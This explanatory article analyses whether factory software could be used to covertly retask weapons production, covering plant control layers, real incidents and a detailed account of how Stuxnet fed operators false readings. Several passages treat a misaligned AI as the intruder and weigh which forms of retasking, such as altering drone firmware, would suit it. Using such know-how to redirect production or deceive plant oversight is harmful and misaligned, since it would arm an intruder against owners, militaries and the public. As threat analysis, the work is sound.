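# Covert retasking of weapons production through factory software and industrial control systems

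## How software directs a factory

Most factories of any size now run on software. Staff use office software to enter customer orders, buy materials and send invoices. Other software controls physical equipment. It opens valves, starts motors, moves robot arms and logs sensor readings. Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from office information technology (IT). In its 2023 guide to securing OT, NIST, the US standards institute, lists the defense industry among the sectors that use it.

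Anyone who can alter this software can alter some of what the plant does. Covert retasking is the idea that an intruder could use this access to secretly change what a plant makes, how much, to what specification or for whom, while the plant appears to run normally. How far that could go depends on how much of a factory's output is determined by software and how much by people, tools and the parts on hand. Following a single order is the easiest way to see how much each contributes.

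### One order, from the office to the line and back

Suppose an army orders 500 small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. The imaginary plant that takes the order is more automated than many real drone makers.

The order goes first into the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the business software that holds customer orders, purchases and stock. A clerk enters the customer, the model, the quantity and the delivery date. The ERP system calculates how many motors, frames and batteries 500 drones need, subtracts what is in the storeroom and lists the shortfall. At this stage, the software only does calculations on data people have entered. Managers decide whether to take the order, and a buyer chooses the supplier. An entry in the ERP system cannot replace motors that no supplier has shipped.

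From there the order passes to the manufacturing execution system (MES), which turns orders into jobs on the shop floor and records what came off the line. *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*, a 2020 security study by Maggi and Pogliani, traces this chain on a teaching line at the Politecnico di Milano that makes toy mobile phones. The line cost about €250,000 and uses the same kind of equipment as commercial production floors. It has seven stations, each with its own machine, controller and operator display. A robot places a circuit board in a plastic case, a camera checks the half-built unit, and a press closes the lid, steps that resemble drone assembly fairly closely. On this line a business decision becomes data in the ERP system or some other database, the data determine which jobs the MES schedules, and the jobs determine which routines the controllers run.

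The MES gets the instructions it sends down the line from a recipe, the stored set of parameters for making one product. In Milan a recipe is a template, a sequence of generic actions that becomes instructions for each station once someone supplies the number of items and the variant. The recipe for the 500 drones might contain the order of assembly, the tightness of each screw, the version of the drone's internal software and the limits for each test. After a person writes the recipe, it applies to every unit without further human decisions until the product changes.

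Maggi and Pogliani distinguish the person who writes recipes from the operator, who watches the line and keeps it supplied, and the programmer, who writes the low-level instructions for robots and drills. Some of these people may not work for the factory. A contractor might write a robot program on a personal laptop and bring it in on portable media, so the factory's IT staff never have full control of the computer it was written on.

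On the shop floor, the recipe reaches the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that read sensors and drive valves, motors and other equipment. NIST describes the basic mechanism as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to the controller, which compares it with a set point, or target value, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve or motor. The loop then repeats, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. In the drone plant, one PLC runs the conveyor and stops each carrier at the right station. A robot arm with its own controller and program lifts a circuit board into the frame, and an electric screwdriver turns until it reaches the set tightness.

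Tooling and parts limit what software can make a factory do. A gripper that fits one circuit board may not hold another, and a robot that reaches into a tray picks up whatever a worker put there. Even on the Milan line, a showpiece of automation, the operator checks that there are enough parts, starts production from the display at the first station, refills the boxes, and removes the finished phone when prompted by a message.

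Real drone makers rely on people much more than that. ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026) describes a Ukrainian military workshop in which one specialist assembles and solders, another looks after repeaters and ground equipment, and a third installs the drones' internal software and tests them. Factories are faster, largely because they have reorganized the same work. At the Ukrainian company Vyrii Industries, one person used to build four to six drones a day, according to Volynskyi's *A drone made every three minutes* (2026). The company then split the job into stages along a line, which now produces a drone every three minutes. At that pace the order for 500 would take about 25 hours. In the United States, Payload's *Solving America's Drone Problem with Soren Monroe-Anderson, CEO of Neros* reports that the drone maker Neros has 200 people and makes roughly 1,000 drones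 a week, or five per employee. The headcount presumably includes engineers and office staff, so the figure is a poor measure of labor on the line, but it doesn't suggest that the factory is fully automated.

Where people do the assembly, the MES affects the product mostly through on-screen instructions that a worker has to read and act on.

Software has the most influence over what a drone does at the end of the production line. *How Are Drones Manufactured*, a page from the production equipment vendor HAHN Automation Group, lists the steps before final testing: workers or machines install the firmware (the software inside the drone), configure the flight controller, calibrate the sensors and set up communications. Two drones with identical parts can behave quite differently after these steps, and changes made at this stage are the least visible from outside.

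Next, a test station runs the motors, reads the sensors and checks the battery and radio, and its software compares the results with stored limits. People set those limits and decide how much testing to pay for. In The Christian Science Monitor's *On Ukraine's homefront, a DIY drone industry helps fill military's needs*, from December 2024, a volunteer maker says that each of his group's drones gets a test flight, unlike more mass-produced ones. He was comparing his own product with a competitor's, so his claim is weak evidence about the big manufacturers. Still, a line that produces a drone every three minutes could plausibly fly only a sample.

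The MES also collects information from the factory floor. In Milan each carrier has a radio tag, so the MES can track every part from station to station. HAHN Automation Group's *How Automation Improves Quality and Traceability in Drone Manufacturing* describes a record for each serial number that may include component batches, screw tightness, calibration and test results, and the time of each step. In older practice, workers typed in such values or wrote them on a card. Plex's *BETA Technologies Reimagines Air Transportation*, a customer story from a company that sells an MES, describes an electric-aircraft maker that is connecting its torque drivers and battery testers directly to the system. This is meant to keep operator error out of the data, but it also means that no person handles a tool's reading before it enters the permanent record.

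Finally, the MES reports 500 finished drones to the ERP system, which reduces the stock figures and prompts an invoice. People still have to count the boxes, load the truck and get a signature on delivery.

### The levels of a factory network

Engineers usually draw these systems as a stack. The common version comes from the Purdue Reference Model, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) used in the mid-1990s as the basis for its five-level ISA-95 standard.

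| Level | What happens there | Typical systems | In the drone order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Business planning, over months, weeks and days | ERP | The clerk enters 500 drones; the buyer orders motors |
| 3 | Management of production, from days down to seconds | MES, recipe storage, historian, SCADA | The order becomes jobs; the recipe goes to the stations |
| 2 | Automatic control, in fractions of a second | PLCs and other controllers | The conveyor stops; the screwdriver starts |
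| 1 | Sensing and moving | Sensors, motors, valves | A sensor measures the tightness of a screw |
| 0 | The physical process | None | The drone takes shape |

SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, is software that staff use to supervise a process, usually through displays that show the state of the equipment and let an operator change set points. NIST uses the term mainly for sites spread over long distances, such as pipelines and water networks, but factories also use it for their own supervisory screens.

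Sources disagree about which level some systems belong to. ISA puts PLCs at level 2 and SCADA at level 3, and the table follows it. Maggi and Pogliani put PLCs at level 1 and SCADA, with the operator displays, at level 2. The difference matters little, since the standard classifies activities and leaves the choice of technology open. More importantly, an order loses its context as it moves down the levels. The ERP system records the customer and the contract, whereas a PLC on the conveyor may have only a target speed and a stop signal.

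The levels also work on different timescales. According to OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, "real time" at level 3 means a few seconds after something happens on the shop floor, while at level 4 it can mean daily, or a few hours after the end of a shift. The office therefore receives information about the factory late and in summary.

Network designers use the same stack to decide which computers may exchange data. NIST recommends that traffic pass only between neighboring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot reach a PLC directly. Plant networks were once meant to be completely isolated, but NIST's *Cybersecurity for the Manufacturing Sector* acknowledges that many now connect to office networks and the internet for business reasons.

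Two further computers matter a good deal for anyone who wants to change a factory's behavior, or to find out whether someone has.

The engineering workstation is the computer engineers use to program controllers and robots. The ERP system and the MES mostly choose among existing programs, while people write and replace those programs on the workstation. On the Milan line, the workstation is permanently connected to the production floor and shared by several users. Sometimes a workstation is used only to load programs that a contractor wrote elsewhere. Many PLCs also have a physical key switch that can restrict reprogramming, and NIST advises plants to leave the key in the "Run" position except while someone is reprogramming the device.

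The historian is a database of past readings. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Historian* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, historians collect measurements, events, alerts and alarms from the process. Business analysts want these data as well as engineers, so the historian often needs a link to the corporate network. Many vendors have the system send data to that network so that office computers don't need to connect to the plant. In the drone plant, the MES record shows that unit 212 passed its tests, while the historian holds the past six months of readings from the screwdriver, which an engineer might use to notice that the tool is wearing out. The MES and the historian draw on the same sensors and controllers.

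### Chemicals, machining and assembly

A drone plant is only one kind of weapons plant. NIST built laboratory models of two types of manufacturing, an assembly-line work cell and a continuous chemical process. Weapons production also needs machining, in which a tool cuts metal to shape. An artillery round involves all three, since it has a machined steel body, a chemical filling and an assembled fuze. These parts often come from different plants.

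Explosives and propellant are chemical products, and chemical plants commonly use a distributed control system (DCS). In a DCS, a central supervisory system sends set points to many local controllers, which each keep one part of the process near its target. NIST describes operators who work through displays, which they need when a vessel is closed because they cannot see a reaction drift by a few degrees. Software controls temperature, flow and mixing time, so it strongly affects the quality of the output. It has much less effect on which substance the plant makes, which depends on the raw materials in the tanks and on what the vessels and pipes allow. The same should be true of explosives plants, although an older plant may well have more manual steps and fewer loops for software to control.

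Software controls a part's shape most directly in machining. A shell body starts as a piece of steel, and on a computer-controlled machine tool a program sets the cutter's path and so largely determines the shape. NIST describes a manufacturing cell in which a machine controller processes the part, a robot controller handles raw stock and finished pieces, and a supervisory system coordinates the two. Such a cell can run with few people nearby. The size of the blank, the cutters in the rack and the clamps that hold the work limit what a program can make, and a machinist may need to change all of these before the machine can cut a different shape.

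Software's control is loosest in assembly. According to NIST, a PLC can run an automobile line with minimal human involvement, while a small-drone shop where workers use soldering irons is near the opposite extreme. Software sets the number of drones built, the assembly sequence, the firmware and the threshold for passing tests, but the buyer has already determined nearly everything else about the drone by ordering the parts.

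Could an intruder, particularly a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend), use this software to make a weapons plant secretly produce something other than what its owners ordered? If software can make only part of this change, would the people, materials and inspections needed for the rest reveal it?

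## What covert retasking is and what it would require

In covert retasking, a person, state or AI system changes what a plant makes, how much, to what specification or for whom, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The plant keeps running and turns out goods that work, and whoever made the change has a use for them.

Other attacks on factories lack at least one of these. A saboteur wants to break equipment or spoil output and gains nothing from owning the product. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while operators saw normal readings, was sabotage because its makers had no use for the uranium. A shutdown stops production, and everybody notices. Someone who steals finished goods doesn't change what the plant makes.

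Retasking a plant to build for a different recipient can look like theft, because the intruder ends up with the goods either way. The difference is whether production changed. If an intruder enters a false customer in the ERP system and the plant builds 200 drones for it, that is retasking, because the plant has made something it would not otherwise have made. It is theft if the intruder instead changes the delivery address on 200 drones already in the warehouse.

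Whether an alteration is sabotage or retasking also depends on its purpose. Suppose an intruder changes the firmware so that the drones stop obeying the army's pilots. This is sabotage if the intruder only wants to deprive the army of its drones, and retasking if the intruder wants to fly them. An investigator who has only the altered firmware might not be able to tell which it was.

Retasking takes several forms, which the table orders by how far the goods depart from what the owner ordered.

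| Form | In the order for 500 drones | What must change besides software |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The plant builds 600 | Parts and working hours for 100 more, and somewhere for them to go |
| Product mix | 100 of the 500 are another model the plant already builds | Parts for that model |
| Specification | The drones have a different battery, or pass a looser test | Sometimes a part, sometimes nothing |
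| Software loaded into the product | The drones behave differently in flight | Nothing |
| Wholly new product | The line builds a ground robot | Parts, fixtures, test equipment and trained staff |

Physical effort doesn't rise steadily down the table. Changing the drone's software takes less physical work than adding one drone to the order, which needs four more motors. A new product takes far more physical work than everything above it.

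### Cases at the edge of the definition

In September 2025 a cyberattack led the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to stop production at its UK factories for five weeks. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that the attack cost the country an estimated £1.9 billion and affected around 5,000 businesses. The cost estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades British cyber incidents. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to a loose hacking collective called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters.

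The JLR incident was a shutdown, partly caused by the company itself. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 2 September, JLR said it had shut down its own systems to limit the damage. By 25 September, according to a second *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), it had increased its invoicing capacity and brought back its parts logistics center and a financial system. On 7 October JLR (2025) announced that its engine and battery plants in the West Midlands would restart the next day.

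Nobody used JLR's software to build a different car, and the public knew of the attack within a day or so of the stoppage. The case shows how much a modern factory depends on its office systems. But even a large number of cyberattacks on factories would be poor evidence for retasking, because an attacker can stop a plant without understanding how it makes things, obtaining extra parts, or keeping the attack secret.

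A case at the port of Antwerp involved more deception. Between 2011 and 2013, drug traffickers used hackers to break into the computers of companies at the port. The gang had hidden drugs in legitimate shippers' containers. According to Ti Insight, a logistics publication, the break-in gave the gang a container's location and the security codes that released it, so the gang's drivers could collect it before the customer arrived.

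ASIS International's *Hackers Turn to Cargo Crime* (2014) adds that the hackers changed the data about containers to make the cargo look like something ordinary, such as bananas or timber. BBC's *Police warning after drug traffickers' cyber-attack* makes a somewhat different claim, that the hackers breached the systems that controlled where containers were and how they moved. Whether or not the hackers altered the records, the crime belongs with theft because no factory made anything differently.

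The scheme still needed people at the port. Someone had to drive the truck, and according to ASIS International, the intruders entered the building to plant devices after a firewall shut them out. SecurityWeek's *Belgian Police Seize Huge Drug Haul as Hackers Tracked Down* reports that the case came to light when hacked shippers called the police, who seized about a ton each of heroin and cocaine. Similar schemes followed. OCCRP's *Inside Job* uses court records to describe a Dutch hacker who sold traffickers data from the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp and advised them on which containers would best hide contraband. He also depended on buyers who could move the goods.

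Factories have also made unauthorized goods without any hacking. *Not exactly counterfeit*, Parloff's article in Fortune, describes what investigators in Asia call the "third shift" or "ghost shift". In his example, a US company orders 20,000 dresses from a factory abroad. The factory fills the order during its two daytime shifts, then makes another 10,000 at night and sells them secretly.

The quantities can be large. In late 2001 Too Inc., which ran a chain of girls' clothing stores, discovered that the discounter TJ Maxx was selling 653,000 of its garments in 31 styles, many more than Too had ever ordered from its suppliers. When Too sued, its lawyers admitted they weren't sure whether the clothes were counterfeits or extra runs by Too's own contractors.

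In cases like these, the factory's owner usually takes part in the scheme, and the brand is deceived. They therefore fall outside covert retasking, which deceives the plant's owner. A night run that staff organized without the owner's knowledge would fit the definition, even if it involved no software. The distinction matters in weapons production because armies often buy from private manufacturers. A manufacturer that secretly sold extra shells would be cheating the army, but this would not be covert retasking, because the plant's owner would know.

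The third shift is nonetheless the best evidence that a factory can produce unauthorized goods for some time without the wronged party noticing. That works because the people on the factory floor cooperate. An intruder who works only through software has no accomplices, but may not need any to increase the quantity produced, because workers will presumably build whatever appears on their screens as a normal job.

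These schemes are often detected through orders for materials. Parloff describes Horace Chang, who made New Balance shoes under license in China. In 1999 the company told him to cut back on an inexpensive style, but he ordered materials for 450,000 pairs, and New Balance's sourcing department reported it. An arbitrator later found that Chang had sold at least 200,000 pairs after his contracts ended, though it is unclear whether he made them after they ended or was selling old stock. New Balance now monitors how many security tags it issues. GenuOne sells software that tracks how many tagged components a contractor orders, since too many suggests a third shift and too few suggests that the contractor is substituting inferior parts.

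### Six conditions

For an intruder to retask a weapons plant through its software, all of the following would have to be true.

1. Software governs the change the intruder wants. A recipe can alter the tightness of a screw, but it can't put different motors in a worker's tray.
2. The intruder can reach that software. An ERP system with a link to the internet is a different target from a PLC whose key switch is in the "Run" position.
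3. The intruder has the process knowledge, the understanding of that plant's physics, equipment and settings, to make the change work and not simply ruin the batch.
4. The materials, tooling and staff at the plant permit the change.
5. The change stays unnoticed for long enough to yield a useful quantity of goods.
6. The altered goods serve the intruder, either because someone can collect them or because they do what the intruder wants in the hands of the rightful customer.

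The plan fails if any one of these requirements is not met, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. An intruder who adds five drones to an order of 500 needs few extra parts and might well escape notice, but gains only five drones. Adding 5,000 would be worth more but harder to hide, because it would take 20,000 more motors, ten times the working hours and many more boxes in the warehouse.

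How hard the last condition is to meet depends on the intruder. A state can send agents to collect a shipment, much as the Antwerp gang sent drivers. A misaligned AI with no human accomplices would have to hire people or deceive a freight company into delivering the goods. Altering the software inside the product avoids this problem, because the customer takes delivery as usual and the intruder only needs to influence the drones later. This form of retasking has the lightest physical demands, and for an AI it may also be the most useful.

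The time an intruder must avoid detection also varies. A line as fast as Vyrii's would finish the order in about a day, so a change would have to go unnoticed during that time and until the customer used the drones. Switching the line to a new product would leave the intruder at risk of detection for months.

### What a new product demands

Companies have openly switched factories to new products under great pressure, and their experience gives some idea of what a secret switch would involve. One of the fastest and best-documented switches was in 2020, when General Motors (GM) began making ventilators for COVID-19 patients with Ventec Life Systems, a small medical device company near Seattle that could make only about 200 a month.

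GM and Ventec executives first spoke on 17 March. According to General Motors (2020), the carmaker contacted its suppliers on 20 March and had a plan to source every part within 72 hours. Crews began preparing a GM site in Kokomo, Indiana, on 25 March, and mass production started on 14 April. According to a later General Motors release (2020), the teams delivered the full federal order of 30,000 ventilators in 154 days, finishing one about every seven minutes.

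GM went from a first phone call to mass production in four weeks, which is evidence that factories can switch products quickly. The list of what GM needed to do this is just as informative.

It needed 900 components from nearly 100 suppliers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Automakers Pivot to Produce Ventilators, Respirators, and Face Masks*. Some of those suppliers had never made their component before. MedTech Dive, which interviewed the head of the company that supplied the test equipment, reports that the team redesigned some ventilators because parts ran short.

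Making ventilators at GM's Kokomo plant required equipment that the plant did not have. The supplier Velentium had to deliver 141 test systems in five weeks, and GM often chartered private jets to fly them from Houston to Kokomo. Velentium's chief executive, Dan Purvis, said that without the test stands he couldn't send a ventilator down the line.

GM also hired more than 1,000 people, many of whom had never built a ventilator. Purvis recalled that on the first day "we maybe built one or two or zero". Output rose as workers learned the job and suppliers began sending good parts. The Kokomo building was a closed electronics plant with clean rooms, which IEEE Spectrum describes as easier to convert than a car assembly or engine plant.

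Finally, GM had money and legal authority. The federal contract was worth $489 million, and Purvis credited the Defense Production Act with letting the team move its orders, flights and trucks ahead of others. An intruder could not have done any of this through the plant's existing controllers, including building the test stands and training the workers.

Ventilators are harder to make than most products, though, because they are regulated medical devices and patients can die if they fail. Ford's project of the same year suggests how much the choice of product matters. Ford and General Electric chose a simplified design that runs on air pressure instead of electricity. Manufacturing Automation's *GM, Ford complete US contracts to build breathing machines* (2020) reports that Ford made 50,000 of them for $336 million in a converted portion of a factory near Detroit. That is about $6,700 each,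 compared with about $16,300 for GM's, although the two contracts may have covered different things. An FPV drone is simpler still, so switching a factory to drones is probably easier than switching it to ventilators.

France's attempt to build military drones with car industry methods is a closer comparison. The French defense procurement agency approached the carmaker Renault in July 2024. According to *Choc des cultures*, an AFP report published by Boursorama, six defense companies let Renault's engineers take their drones apart. The engineers began by counting the screws, and a drone with a one-meter wingspan had 200. Renault then helped redesign the drones so that a car-style line could make them. For Chorus, a long-range strike drone developed with the aviation company Turgis Gaillard, this meant making the wings and fuselage smaller, simpler and suitable for automatic welding.

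Renault builds a van every 90 seconds at another plant, but it chose to set up a new line for its Chorus military drone in an empty building. Journal de l'Économie's *Renault adapte son usine du Mans au drone militaire Chorus* (2026) describes the building as a former warehouse of 5,000 square meters at Renault's Le Mans plant, which nearly 100 trucks cleared out. About 100 of the Le Mans site's 1,400 employees volunteered for a first team of about 30, and Renault expected the line to be operational at the end of 2026. Forbes Croatia's *Renault kreće s proizvodnjom velikih i jeftinijih vojnih dronova* reports a state contract of about €90 million for the drone's development and the line, and says Renault does not regard the project as a conversion of existing factories.

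More than two years will have passed between the agency's first approach and a working line at Le Mans. Much of that time went on design, negotiation and finding partners, so it is a poor guide to how long the physical work takes. Companies behind other French projects hope to move faster. Loeve and Guillaume (2026), in *France’s drone production shifts from policy ambition to factory floor*, report that the drone maker Delair and the German car parts supplier Schaeffler joined forces in June 2026 and aim to make around 100 drones a day on a French line by November, five months later.

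Renault's other drone project shows how a factory built for volume loses flexibility. Thales, a French defense company, makes about 100 of its Toutatis attack drones a year using 3D printing. According to Euronext, the partnership with Renault will replace the printers with injection molding, which forces melted plastic into a mold. Renault Group's *Military drones and multi-role vehicles* reports that engineers cut the number of components by 20% and fasteners by 40% to reach 1,000 drones a month.

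A printer can make a new part from a new file, but molding a new part requires a new mold. The workshop that software could most easily switch to a new part may therefore be the one with the lowest output. The comparison is rough, because Thales's low volume presumably also reflects a lack of orders, and a company could buy more printers. Still, an intruder who wanted thousands of new drones would find most of the capacity in plants whose molds, fixtures and test stands are made for a particular design.

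The intruder could get around some of this by having staff do the physical work on instructions that appear to come from management. Workers would order molds and install fixtures openly, and only the people at the top would be unaware. This is the most worrying version for a plant where an AI system already writes purchase orders and work schedules, because staff there would routinely follow its instructions.

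Covert retasking still looks implausible for a large conversion. The GM project involved union leaders, local officials, federal agencies and a supplier network across several countries, and any of them might have called an executive. Governments also raise such projects directly with company leaders. Fox Business' *Trump administration taps automakers to boost weapons production in WWII-style push* (2026) reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that Pentagon officials discussed weapons production with top executives at GM and Ford. But a small change, such as a new bracket or a different battery supplier, needs only a buyer and perhaps a technician, who might have no reason to question it.

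Materials, tooling and staff therefore nearly rule out a secret switch to a wholly new product at any useful scale. They do much less to prevent smaller forms of retasking. A factory making extra drones of the same model already has the tools and skills, so the constraint is parts. Each drone needs a frame, a battery and four motors, and someone has to pay for them. Counting these parts can reveal the extra drones, and the same kind of count led New Balance to Horace Chang. It works only if the person counting has figures that the intruder cannot change.

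## Stuxnet and its falsified readings

An intruder who retasked a plant would have to keep its staff from noticing. The most closely studied case of software that deceived a plant's staff is Stuxnet, which targeted the Iranian uranium plant at Natanz. Stuxnet involved two attacks, which first appeared a year or two apart. The first raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while operators watched a recording of normal readings. The second spun the centrifuges too fast, and the experts who took the malware apart disagree about whether it used a recording at all. The popular version of the story merges the two attacks, with the centrifuges spinning until they broke while operators watched the recording.

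Those experts come from Symantec, a US security company that published a long dossier on the code in 2010 and updated it in February 2011, and from the consultancy of Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control system security. Neither firm had access to the plant. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet Analysis and Symantec's Dossier Update* (2011) says that the code shows what Stuxnet's makers intended, but that nobody outside can be sure what it did at Natanz.

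### A plant that expected breakages

Natanz enriches uranium, raising the proportion of the isotope that nuclear fuel and weapons need. A centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall tube, the rotor, so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so pipes link 164 of them into a cascade of 15 stages. Gas enters at stage 10, and the enriched and depleted gas leave at opposite ends.

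*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) traces Iran's IR-1 centrifuge to a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Iran never got it to run reliably. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. Iran could tolerate these failures because it built centrifuges faster than they broke.

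The Natanz enrichment plant had a Cascade Protection System to keep it running when centrifuges failed. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor. If the machine started to shake, three valves closed to cut it off from the shared pipes, and the rest of the cascade kept running while staff replaced it. The control room displays showed each isolated centrifuge as a grey dot. A press photograph from President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 shows a screen with two of these dots.

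Closing off several centrifuges in one stage raises the gas pressure in the others. Langner thinks Iran solved this by giving each stage a relief valve, which vents excess gas into a dump system. A separate Centrifuge Drive System sets the motor speeds. The first Stuxnet attack targeted the protection system, and the second targeted the drive system.

### The overpressure attack

In November 2007 somebody submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service, and no antivirus company recognized it. Symantec's researchers identified it only years later. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that its makers registered its control servers in November 2005, so the project may have begun two years before the sample appeared.

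The code waited about a month, until the cascades were running steadily, and then recorded 21 snapshots of the plant's sensor signals, one second apart. During the attack it replayed these snapshots in a loop to the plant's own control program, which passed them on to the displays and alarms. The control program kept running on this false data, and its commands no longer reached the valves. Symantec's blog post *Stuxnet 0.5*, about the same version, adds that the code blocked any changes operators tried to make to the valves.

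Meanwhile Stuxnet shut the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked. It closed off every centrifuge in the two stages at each end and none of the 24 in the feed stage. Gas kept flowing in and could not get out, so the pressure rose in the 54 centrifuges still connected.

The relief valves should have prevented the overpressure. Small pressure controllers, separate from the main one, opened each valve when the pressure passed a limit. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that these controllers read any pressure as normal and never opened the valves. If he is right, the attack used two kinds of false reading, a loop of recorded readings sent to the operators and the main control program, and miscalibrated sensor readings sent to the valve controllers.

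It is less clear how far the attackers meant the pressure to rise. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code moved to its final steps when the pressure near the feed stage reached five times its normal value, or after about two hours. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington think tank that Albright heads, estimates the effect of a fivefold rise. The normal pressure at the rotor wall is perhaps 20 to 30 torr. Five times that is 100 to 150 torr, and the gas turns solid at about 130. A solid deposit on the wall could unbalance the rotor and wreck it. The institute calculated that this could destroy up to 30 centrifuges, or about 18% of a cascade.

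Langner doubts that the attackers wanted destruction on this scale, because the code closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges and stopped before a catastrophe. Solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily in the wreckage. He thinks the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they failed early, possibly some time after the attack had ended.

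### The speed attack

The second attack appeared in 2009. Langner gives the speeds in revolutions per minute and Symantec gives the frequency of the motors' power supply, but the figures agree. The IR-1 normally runs at 63,000 rpm (1,050 turns per second). Stuxnet commanded 84,600 rpm (1,410 turns per second) for 15 minutes, then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it commanded the motors to slow to 120 rpm (two turns per second) and return to normal speed, which took 50 minutes in all. After another 27 days the cycle began again.

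An increase of a third in speed sounds survivable, but the stress on a rotor rises with the square of its speed. Every piece of the spinning wall would fly off in a straight line if the rest of the wall didn't pull it inward, and the force needed to hold a mass *m* on a circle of radius *r* at speed *v* is *mv²/r*. In a thin tube this works out to a stress in the wall of *ρv²*, where *ρ* is the density of the metal. The density stays the same, so only the speeds matter:

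(84,600 ÷ 63,000)² = 1.343² ≈ 1.80

The rotor wall therefore has to bear about 80% more stress. That figure excludes the gas, which also presses harder on the wall as the speed rises. Albright and colleagues put the wall's speed at 443 meters per second when the rotor turns 1,410 times per second, and the maximum speed the IR-1's aluminum rotor can withstand at about 440 to 450 meters per second.

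The rotors may never have reached 84,600 rpm (1,410 turns per second). Albright and colleagues found that Stuxnet set one make of motor drive to accelerate by about 0.35 turns per second every second. At that rate, a rotor would take 17 minutes to go from 63,000 to 84,600 rpm, which is longer than the attack lasted. They calculated that it would reach 1,324 or 1,381 turns per second, depending on its starting speed. Both are below the speed at which the metal would certainly fail, although vibration could still break the rotor as it accelerated.

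Vibration was also the danger in the slow run. The IR-1's working speed lies above certain critical speeds at which the rotor shakes violently, and each pass through one of these can break it. If the machines had fully obeyed the command to slow to 120 rpm and speed back up, their rotors would have passed through every critical speed twice. But Albright and colleagues think the machines may again have responded only in part, slowing so gradually that the rotors lost less than 200 turns per second before the attack ended.

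### Where Langner and Symantec differ

Langner says the speed attack did not replay recorded readings, and he calls the belief that it did the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his account, the code suspended the normal control program, which was supposed to update the speeds in the controller's memory. The displays read from that memory, so they kept showing the speeds from before the attack. An unchanging figure would not look odd, because the rotors are supposed to turn at a constant speed. Pressure varies, which is probably why the first attack needed 21 seconds of recorded readings.

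Symantec agrees that Stuxnet halted the normal program. But it also reports in its dossier that Stuxnet recorded the earlier motor frequencies, and that these were "played back to WinCC", the Siemens software that shows operators the state of a process. The two accounts may be partly compatible. Langner rules out the 21-second loop inside the controller, which he says would not work on the smaller model that ran the motors. Symantec places the playback outside the controller, in the software that carried data from it to the Windows computer with the displays.

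An operator at a screen would have seen normal speeds in either case. Nobody may have been watching one, since Langner found no WinCC screen in any footage of the Natanz control rooms.

Symantec describes a further deception that targeted engineers instead of operators. If an engineer used an infected workstation to read a controller's program, Stuxnet removed its own additions from the returned copy. The engineer would have seen the original program while the controller ran the altered one.

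The two groups also disagreed about the valve attack. The 2010 versions of Stuxnet still contained code for it, which Symantec judged unfinished and inactive in its 2011 dossier. The Langner Group thought that implausible, since its lab tests showed that Stuxnet checked controllers for traces of the code. The 2007 version largely settled the matter when it was discovered, because it contained a complete valve attack. Langner accepted in his 2013 paper that the later versions no longer ran it. He had also assumed that the attackers started with the simple speed attack and moved on to the more complex valve attack, but the 2007 version showed that the valve attack came first.

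A smaller dispute concerns about 25 valves, which McDonald and colleagues thought controlled the flow of gas into and out of each stage. The Langner Group replied that the first 15 are relief valves, and pointed to a control room display on which arrows lead from them to a separate collecting pipe. ISIS also thought that most of the valves could belong to the dump system. If so, the code emptied the cascade and removed the excess pressure when it opened most of them near the end of the attack.

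| | Overpressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known sample | November 2007 | June 2009 |
| System attacked | Cascade Protection System | Centrifuge Drive System |
| What changed | Valves shut on 110 of 164 centrifuges per cascade | Speed up to 84,600 rpm, and about a month later down toward 120 |
| Length of one run | Up to a little over two hours | 15 or 50 minutes |
| What displays showed | 21 seconds of earlier readings in a loop | Earlier speeds, frozen (Langner) or played back (Symantec) |

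### What could have exposed it, and what did

The plant's history of breakages helped hide both attacks. When a rotor cracked, the protection system isolated it as usual, another grey dot appeared, and staff fetched a replacement from stock. According to Langner, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in reserve. He estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into disguising the damage as poor reliability.

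The disguise had weak points, particularly in the second attack, and the easiest to notice was the noise. A cascade of 164 centrifuges that slowed almost to a stop and sped up again would have sounded different, and the code could do this to as many as six cascades at once. Even if the rotors lost only 200 turns per second, as Albright and colleagues thought possible, the pitch would have dropped by three or four semitones. Langner suspects that staff missed the change because they wore ear protection in the cascade hall.

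Engineers might also have used the diagnostic tools in the controllers' software to notice that the normal control program stopped for up to an hour at a time, but they would first have needed a reason to suspect the motor speeds. Stuxnet also made infected display computers query the controllers every five seconds for data that a clean system would not contain. Langner's team saw this traffic in its lab and thought any specialist who examined it would have understood it within hours. But a former member of Iran's computer emergency team told him that the Iranian team did no testing of its own in 2010.

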